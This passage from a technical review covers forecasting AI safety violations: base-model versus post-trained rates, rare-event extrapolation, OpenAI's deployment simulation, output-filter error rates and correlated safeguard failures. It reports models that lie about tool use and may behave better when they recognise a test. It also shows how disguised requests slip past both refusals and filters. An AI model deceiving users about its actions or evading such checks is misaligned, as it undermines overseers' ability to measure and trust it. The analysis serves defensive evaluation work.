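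Base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families gave the two sides of the coin roughly equal probability at every size. Most of the post-trained versions gave more probability to the side assigned to the harmless task, but the amount varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B gave that side about 54% and Qwen 2.5 14B about 83%. The effect generally grew with size within each family, although one small Gemma model slightly favoured the harmful task.

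Nguyen traced the effect through OLMo 3 and 3.1, whose developers publish a copy of each model from every stage of post-training. In the version built for conversation, the effect appeared mainly at the DPO stage. It never appeared in a version built for reasoning, which went through the same stages. The conversational model's DPO data compared answers to chat messages, while the reasoning model's compared stronger and weaker reasoning. The content of the preference data therefore probably matters more than the training method.

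The coin flip measures what a model expects a user to type, so it does not directly measure violations by the assistant. When Nguyen asked six post-trained models directly which task they would prefer, all six chose the harmless one every time. But the harmful tasks that an assistant rejected most strongly also tended to produce the largest coin-flip bias, so the two measurements seem to be related. If some part of a model's refusal behaviour is likewise absent from the base model, only a test during or after post-training could detect it.

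### Earlier tests with social bias

Before chatbots were common, researchers asked a similar question about gender and racial bias. They measured bias inside a pretrained model, then checked whether it predicted unfair results in an application built on that model.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They measured bias in the embeddings, for example by how much closer male words lay to career words than female words did. They made the embeddings more or less biased and used them to build hundreds of systems that either detected hate speech or worked out which person a pronoun refers to. They compared the systems' error rates between groups.

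Bias in the embeddings had no reliable relationship with bias in the applications that used them. The clearest link was a moderate correlation for pronouns with word2vec embeddings, but it disappeared with fastText. In some of the hate-speech tests, more biased embeddings coincided with less biased applications.

Mismatched measurements caused part of the failure. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both measurements and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when bias in the model and bias in the application were measured on different datasets. Content filters could easily have the same problem, since a rate measured on one set of ransomware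 requests may not predict violations on another set, even for the same model.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested RoBERTa, a more modern language model. They finetuned it to guess people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Bias before finetuning correlated with bias afterwards, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxic comments. But most of the correlation came from the finetuning data, which contained the same stereotypes as the pretraining data.

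Reducing the bias before finetuning had little effect. The classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". A model with no pretraining developed nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations. But pretraining had some lasting influence, since balancing the numbers of men and women in the finetuning data hardly changed the pretrained model's bias. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a model's bias score can change while its behaviour in use stays the same.

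A correlation of 0.59 between the base rate and the later rate would be of some use for deciding which categories to work on first, even if the base rate doesn't cause the later rate. But if the two rates are correlated because they share a cause, the forecast fails once someone changes one of them directly. A developer who filters the pretraining data to lower a base rate, and then takes the lower rate as a sign that the category has become easier, could be making the mistake that Steed and colleagues describe.

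Prompting gives much more consistent results than finetuning, which is partly to be expected because a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) reports a strong correlation between a model's own gender bias and its bias when prompted to do a task, even when the prompt told it to be fair or biased. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.97 or more when models reason step by step. It also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and concluded that the tuning didn't significantly affect how bias carried over.

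### Removing the knowledge instead

A base model can have a low rate because it doesn't know how to produce the content. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) created this situation by removing text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of pretraining and kept the harmless ones.

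The filtered models scored at about chance on hazardous biology questions when they weren't shown answer options, and their general knowledge didn't decline. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't turn these models into assistants, so the experiment doesn't compare rates before and after post-training. The low score would probably persist, since post-training doesn't normally teach virology, and further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 questions when the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper. So a base model tested without web search could have a much lower rate than the finished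 product with web search.

The same paper suggests why removing data worked here, even though clean data made models harder to control in other experiments. Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them leaves the model without that knowledge. A tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may need training examples of it to learn to avoid it. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, and the poor safety of the model that Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text.

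The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't cover every case. It fits the filtered model of Tice and colleagues less well, because their test measured a tendency, yet filtering out text about AI lowered the rate both before post-training (from 45% to 31%) and after it (from 34% to 28%).

### When the order held and when it reversed

Both reversals involved a base model that had read many examples of the unwanted behaviour alongside its ordinary text. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the order held when the bad examples came late, when the synthetic examples showed good behaviour, and when the researchers filtered the text. A high base rate therefore seems least reliable as a warning when it comes from long exposure to the content. The evidence comes from two sets of small models, and Tice and colleagues' long-exposure models also saw about ten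 times as many bad examples as their late-exposure models.

The aim of the post-training probably matters too. The models mostly kept their order where the safety data had little to do with the tested behaviour. Training aimed directly at deception and power-seeking might have brought all eleven models down to similar rates, or changed their order.

The size of the gap between base models is a poor guide, on its own, to whether their order will hold after training. A gap of 6 percentage points reversed in one experiment and a gap of 14 held, but the toxicity gap, which was 15 points on a separate scale, also reversed. Among models that all started below 10%, base rates did not predict rates after training.

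A developer usually needs to compare many kinds of content in one base model, which is a different comparison from the one in these experiments. The closest evidence comes from the two sets of questions that Tice and colleagues used. In all eleven models, the set with the higher rate in the base model also had the higher rate after post-training with the "harmless" prompt. But both sets covered the same kinds of behaviour, and the models shared much of their training data, so the eleven results are far from independent.

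Li and colleagues' results on two sets of prompts were less consistent. Both models were more toxic on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts at the start, and remained so after supervised finetuning and after DPO. Steering the model with toxic data reversed the order at every strength, possibly because the researchers had trained their probes on ToxiGen. Nobody appears to have measured a wide range of prohibited content, from insults to malware, in the same model before and after post-training.

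## Forecasting rare violations across a whole deployment

After training a model, developers still have to estimate how often it will break the rules in public use. A popular chatbot receives far more messages than any test contains, so a test of a thousand prompts can easily miss a failure that will later happen every day.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test prompts without a violation. If its true violation rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. In general, n tests without a violation give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

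A model with a violation rate of 0.3% would produce 3,000 violations over a million queries, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce ten. Both could pass the same 1,000 tests. To lower the bound to one violation per million queries, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

The bound assumes that the test prompts resemble real queries and that the grader catches every violation. Also, running ten prompts a hundred times each doesn't count as 1,000 independent tests, because it provides little evidence about other prompts.

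Taking only one answer per prompt also hides failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreak. It took one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

| Model | Requests where the single answer was harmful | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
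|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grader errors may inflate the last column. With 10,000 answers per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one harmless answer for 63% of requests. The grader flagged any of Olmo's answers for only 17.9% of requests, so its errors there must have been rarer than that, but errors could still account for part of every figure.

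### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. The method starts from the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that leads to a violation once in 1,000 answers has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, so a test with one answer per query would almost certainly record it as safe.

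The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −0.8 for 10% and 2.3 for 90%.

Jones and colleagues then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each score, they estimate the share of all queries that would score at least as high and take its logarithm. They fit a straight line relating these logarithms to the scores and extend it to shares too small to observe in the test, such as one query in 100,000.

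Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample roughly follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue, without proving it, that elicitation scores are of this type. They draw an analogy with the way a model's errors shrink during training, and rely on the accuracy of their forecasts as further support.

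The following scores come from an imaginary test of 1,000 queries. Each query's estimated share is its rank divided by 1,001. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred from a graph that Jones and colleagues used this rule.

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score | Log of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13% | −1.50 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 0.47% | −1.68 | −6.22 |
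| 3 | 0.30% | −1.76 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 0.16% | −1.86 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 0.12% | −1.90 | −5.30 |
| 6 | 0.10% | −1.94 | −5.12 |
| 7 | 0.06% | −2.00 | −4.96 |
| 8 | 0.05% | −2.02 | −4.83 |
| 9 | 0.05% | −2.04 | −4.71 |
| 10 | 0.03% | −2.08 | −4.61 |

Least-squares regression gives this line:

log(share) = −3.99 × score − 12.89

The worst of 100,000 queries corresponds to a share of 1/100,000, whose logarithm is −11.51. At that value, the line gives a score of −0.35, which converts to a forecast elicitation probability of 24%, compared with about 1% observed for the worst query in the test. For a million queries, the forecast rises to 45%.

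The result depends heavily on a few queries. If the worst query in the test had an elicitation probability of 2.5% instead of 1.1%, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 41%.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, a helpful-only model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers computed the probability that the tested model would reply to each query with one fixed sentence containing the harmful fact. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

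Forecasts from a line fitted to the ten highest scores missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, missed by 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

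The forecasting method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model too early. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude in tests of 100 queries to 1.3 in tests of 1,000.

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence leaves out the many other ways a model can reveal the same fact. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude. This was an easier task, with at most 10,000 queries to forecast, and reusing the highest probability from the test was off by only 0.47 orders of magnitude.

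They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful sentence if the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if every query looks nearly safe. It is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. With tests of 1,000 queries, these forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

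These forecasts are all for the model alone, without an output filter. The main reported errors also combine base and post-trained models, so readers can't use them to compare rates before and after post-training.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

The method needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by using the fixed sentence, whose probability they could calculate directly.

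In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had studied a much simpler version of the problem. They fed random text to three tiny models with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often each model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them using about four billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

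The best methods used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations did worse, but still better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a new method, also based on activations, to the same task and range of probabilities.

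Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They steered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. A harmful answer that was 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counted as a thousandth of a violation. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling did. The method requires access to the model's weights.

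In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift sampling effort towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's replies. They generate prompts at random, keep those with the most extreme replies, produce variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, and half the prompts produce replies that reach the target after four rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1^4 × 0.5, or 1 in 20,000. They applied the method to excessively long replies in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warn that their figures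 don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because a random process picks the tokens in the prompts.

These methods also measure the model alone, although Eshra and colleagues presumably reached the two commercial models through interfaces with some safeguards in place.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their experiments met this assumption because they randomly split one pool of generated queries. Real users change what they ask, and some deliberately search for queries that produce violations.

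A forecast can fail even when the distribution of messages stays the same. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a jailbreak that works half the time. A test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of including none, in which case its ten highest scores all come from ordinary messages. A line fitted to those scores could badly underestimate the risk from the ten or so jailbreaks in a deployment of 100,000 messages.

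Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates with real messages. They took messages labelled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They also show that the rank rule in the worked example usually makes forecasts too high when the tail really is a straight line. The 34% rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found may therefore not hold for other data.

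Schwarzer and Niekum make the forecast more accurate by changing how the model is trained. During training, they use a small set of inputs to forecast the highest scores in a larger set, and penalise the model for the forecast error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Safety training that lowers every score by the same factor doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because it leaves the shape of the tail unchanged.

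Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording was not meant to trick the tested model. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. The lower figure is hard to check by sampling answers directly, since even 10,000 would probably include no harmful ones.

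They report that estimates from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases reliably predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most queries in the 70% closely resembled queries in the 30%. The second set was also only slightly more than twice as large as the first, so this forecast was much easier than one for a deployment.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a model's misbehaviour using real conversations instead of written test prompts. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release,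 the same grader checks the new model's real replies.

The simulation imitates the production environment, so it is meant to forecast what the whole system, including its safeguards, will show users. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a web search.

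Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, taken from real use, that had made earlier models misbehave. This test covers nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times (92%), while the test of difficult prompts did so seven times (54%).

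Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were on extremism. None of the models had produced a violation on those prompts, so the prompts couldn't show a change. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 16.

The next table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in violations per 100,000 replies. Emotional reliance means encouraging users to depend on the model. Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched.

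| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

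OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. The forecast was too low in eight of the eleven content categories.

The simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

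Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so even the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly with the actual rates.

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before release. They revised the forecasts after release, having improved the simulation but not yet looked at the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

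To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 therefore mattered less than these flaws, although a model with very different abilities might attract very different requests.

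The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with attachments. Someone seeking prohibited content might well prefer one of these routes. None of the 20 categories is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks, the areas where Anthropic uses its strongest filters. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

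### Tools and the suspicion of being tested

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding assistant may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and by the time of the replay the files and websites have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. It could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it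 had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is evidence that the simulation looks realistic to a model, but it does not yet show that forecasts from the simulation are accurate for coding agents.

Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. GPT-5.2 classified complete conversations and labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from ordinary test sets. It explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of conversations in a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own).

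In those comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new model might notice that an older one had written the earlier replies, but GPT-5.4 showed little sign of this. When it continued conversations begun by GPT-5.2, it mentioned being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones from WildChat. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this approach on about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply, then compared the violation rates in 19 categories with those in real ChatGPT use. They ran the replies through the same full set of safeguards as real traffic, so these forecasts also apply to the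 whole system.

The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A forecast of 10 violations per 100,000 replies could therefore mean a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a system meets a target.

Using the data to rank models by how often they misbehave within one category is a more demanding test, since some categories are common in every model. Sheahan and Carroll found a moderate average rank correlation of 0.57 on this test. The method's errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tool use. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools.

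### Why a violation rate isn't yet a forecast of difficulty

With a forecast rate, a developer can calculate how much the safeguards need to improve. If the forecast is 25 violations per 100,000 replies and the target is 1, the safeguards have to stop 96% of the violations that now get through. None of these studies recorded how much labour or training data such an improvement took, or how many harmless answers it blocked, so a developer can't tell from the rate how hard the target will be to reach.

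Wu and Hilton's experiment is an extreme example. They needed elaborate methods to estimate how often a model would produce one particular token, but they point out that a developer worried about a specific token could easily filter it out. Such a filter would be equally simple to build whether the token appeared once in a billion runs or in half of them.

The violation rate across a deployment also combines how often users ask for prohibited content with how often the system provides it. Five violations per 100,000 replies could mean that five people asked and all of them succeeded, or that 5,000 asked and 0.1% succeeded. In the first case the safeguards don't work at all, and ordinary refusal training might fix much of the problem. In the second they already work 99.9% of the time, and the remaining failures are probably hard to prevent. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have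 to grade the requests as well as the replies, and separately measure how much the output filter misses.

The way violations are spread across queries also affects how hard they are to fix. Suppose a million queries lead to 100 violations. If 100 queries fail every time, red-teamers can look for them and the developer can train on them. If every query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, there is no particular query to fix. Jones and colleagues' method could help distinguish these situations because it forecasts the worst query's elicitation probability as well as the total risk.

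Deployment simulation also comes late for planning. OpenAI ran it on models that had already learned to refuse, and by then a developer has done much of the work it wanted to estimate. OpenAI hasn't reported running the same conversations through a helpful-only version, which would give the unconstrained violation rate under realistic use. The difference between that rate and the finished model's would show how much violations had been suppressed.

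## How filter errors and traffic combine

A forecast violation rate tells the builder of an output filter how many prohibited answers to expect. How many of them reach users also depends on the filter's miss rate:

escaped violations = answers × violation rate × miss rate

The violation rate here is the rate after refusals but before the filter. OpenAI's deployment forecasts already include the effect of its safeguards, so multiplying those forecasts by a miss rate would count the filter's effect twice.

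Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 0.1% are prohibited. Its filter misses 5% of prohibited answers and blocks 0.5% of permitted ones. Of the 1,000 prohibited answers, the filter blocks 950 and lets 50 through. It also blocks about 5,000 permitted answers, so only 16% of its blocks are correct. The table applies the same filter to models with higher and lower rates of prohibited answers. The last column gives the miss rate at which 50 prohibited answers would get through.

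| Violation rate | Prohibited answers | Escape | Permitted answers blocked | Blocks that are correct | Miss rate for 50 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 4,950 | 66% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 4,995 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 5 | 5,000 | 2% | 50% |

When the violation rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the same filter lets only 5 violations through, but 98% of its blocks are now mistakes. A developer who judged filters by the share of correct blocks would think this one had become eight times worse.

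The last column shows where a forecast is most useful. If the developer can tolerate 50 escapes per million answers, a model with a 1% violation rate needs a filter that misses at most one prohibited answer in 200. At a 0.01% violation rate, a filter that misses half of them meets the same limit, so the developer could make the filter less strict and block fewer permitted answers. The developer can't work out how many fewer from the violation rate, because that depends on how well the filter can distinguish permitted answers from prohibited ones. For weapon instructions, a developer probably wouldn't accept a filter that misses half, however rare the violations, since anyone who got past it could try again.

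### Too few real violations to test on

A low violation rate also makes the miss rate harder to measure. If a filter misses 50 of 1,000 violations, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 4% to 6.5%. If it misses 5 of 100, the interval runs from about 2% to 11%.

Someone also has to find the violations that the filter misses. Among the answers the example filter lets through, about 1 in 20,000 is a violation at the higher rate and about 1 in 200,000 at the lower rate. A random sample of a few thousand of these answers would probably contain no violations.

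Anthropic's contractor traffic shows how rare the relevant conversations can be. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) recounts that the company's biological-weapons filters didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written in those chats, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from other sources.

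A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.05% would have wrongly blocked about 66,500 of 133 million exchanges, or more than 50 for every flagged transcript. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 5 checked only what people wrote, not the models' answers, and contractors aren't typical users.

Developers can avoid some of this scarcity by generating their own examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for an earlier generation of filters. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, and had a helpful-only model write requests and answers of each kind. They then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples for variety.

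With this method, the supply of training examples doesn't depend on how often the public model breaks the rules. Generated examples may still differ from what users send. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the newer filters.

### Load and error rates

The violation rate predicts how many prohibited answers a filter has to catch, but it is a poor guide to the total number of blocks when violations are rare. In the example, a tenfold drop in the violation rate reduces the total only from about 5,950 to 5,100, because most blocks are false alarms.

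The amount of compute a filter needs depends even less on the violation rate, since the filter has to check every answer. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe that needs little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more. The system refuses only 0.05% of all traffic, so more than 99% of what reaches the second classifier gets through.

The filter's error rates depend largely on how the developer builds it. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data generally caught more violations at the same false alarm rate. When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology interventions by about 85%, it changed the classifier but not the model, so the model's inclinations can't explain the improvement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity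 interventions per session, but that update also included new models.

The unconstrained rate is even less representative of the filter's everyday load, which depends on the constrained rate because refusals stop most prohibited answers before they reach the filter. The unconstrained rate matters when someone gets past the refusals, because the model then behaves more as if nothing restrained it.

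### Refusals and computing cost at Anthropic

Error rates for Anthropic's own filters have varied widely with design. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested with red-teamers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version using the same constitution had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

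The prototype and the chemical-weapons filter both guarded versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the more than hundredfold difference in refusals must come mostly from the filters and how much their rules covered. The 0.38-point increase is also imprecise, since it reflects about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The next table compares the successors. The first row is a newer implementation of the earlier design, and the costs are relative to it.

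| Filter | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system's refusal rate was 87% lower than the original's, at 0.05% compared with 0.38%. However, the two filters guarded different models, and the older measurement covered only chemical weapons. The final system's refusal rate was about a third lower than that of the newer implementation in the table, but slightly higher than those of the two intermediate designs.

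The gains in cost and robustness are more convincing. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than for any of the other three systems.

The last drop in compute, from 27.8 to 3.5, comes mainly from the probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes cases that score between two thresholds to a language model that uses more compute.

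These refusal rates include correct refusals, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the blocks are correct. Anthropic, however, describes the 0.05% rate as covering refusals of harmless queries.

### When refusals and the filter fail together

The 5% miss rate in the example holds only if the developer measured it on the kind of answer that gets past refusals. If the filter misses 30% of those answers because they are harder to recognise than the ones in the test, 300 violations get through instead of 50.

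This can happen even if neither safeguard affects the other. Suppose users make 10,000 requests for prohibited content, of which 9,000 are blunt and 1,000 are disguised as something innocent. If the model answered all of them, the filter would miss 1% of the answers to blunt requests and 41% of the answers to disguised ones, or 5% of all the answers.

But the model refuses most of the blunt requests and answers only 275, while it answers 725 of the disguised ones. The filter misses about 3 of the 275 answers and 297 of the 725, so 300 get through. A developer who had measured the miss rate on a helpful-only model's answers to all 10,000 requests would have forecast that 50 would get through.

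Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for the probability that two safeguards fail on the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between failures. In the example, refusals fail on 10% of requests and the filter would fail on 5%. If these failures were independent, both would occur on 0.5% of requests. Instead, both occur on 3%, a correlation of about 0.38. At these failure rates, this moderate correlation lets through six times as many violations as independent failures would.

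Disguised requests are only one possible cause. Both safeguards may also make errors on content close to the edge of the rules, or share weaknesses because they come from the same model. Sharma and colleagues, for example, built their prototype filters from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model those filters guarded.

Defence in depth means combining several safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares it to nuclear safety, where operators prepare emergency responses even for plants they expect to run reliably. How much a second safeguard adds depends on how often it catches what the first one misses.

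### Measurements of shared failures

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared failures among filters that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that a filter should have stopped. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did.

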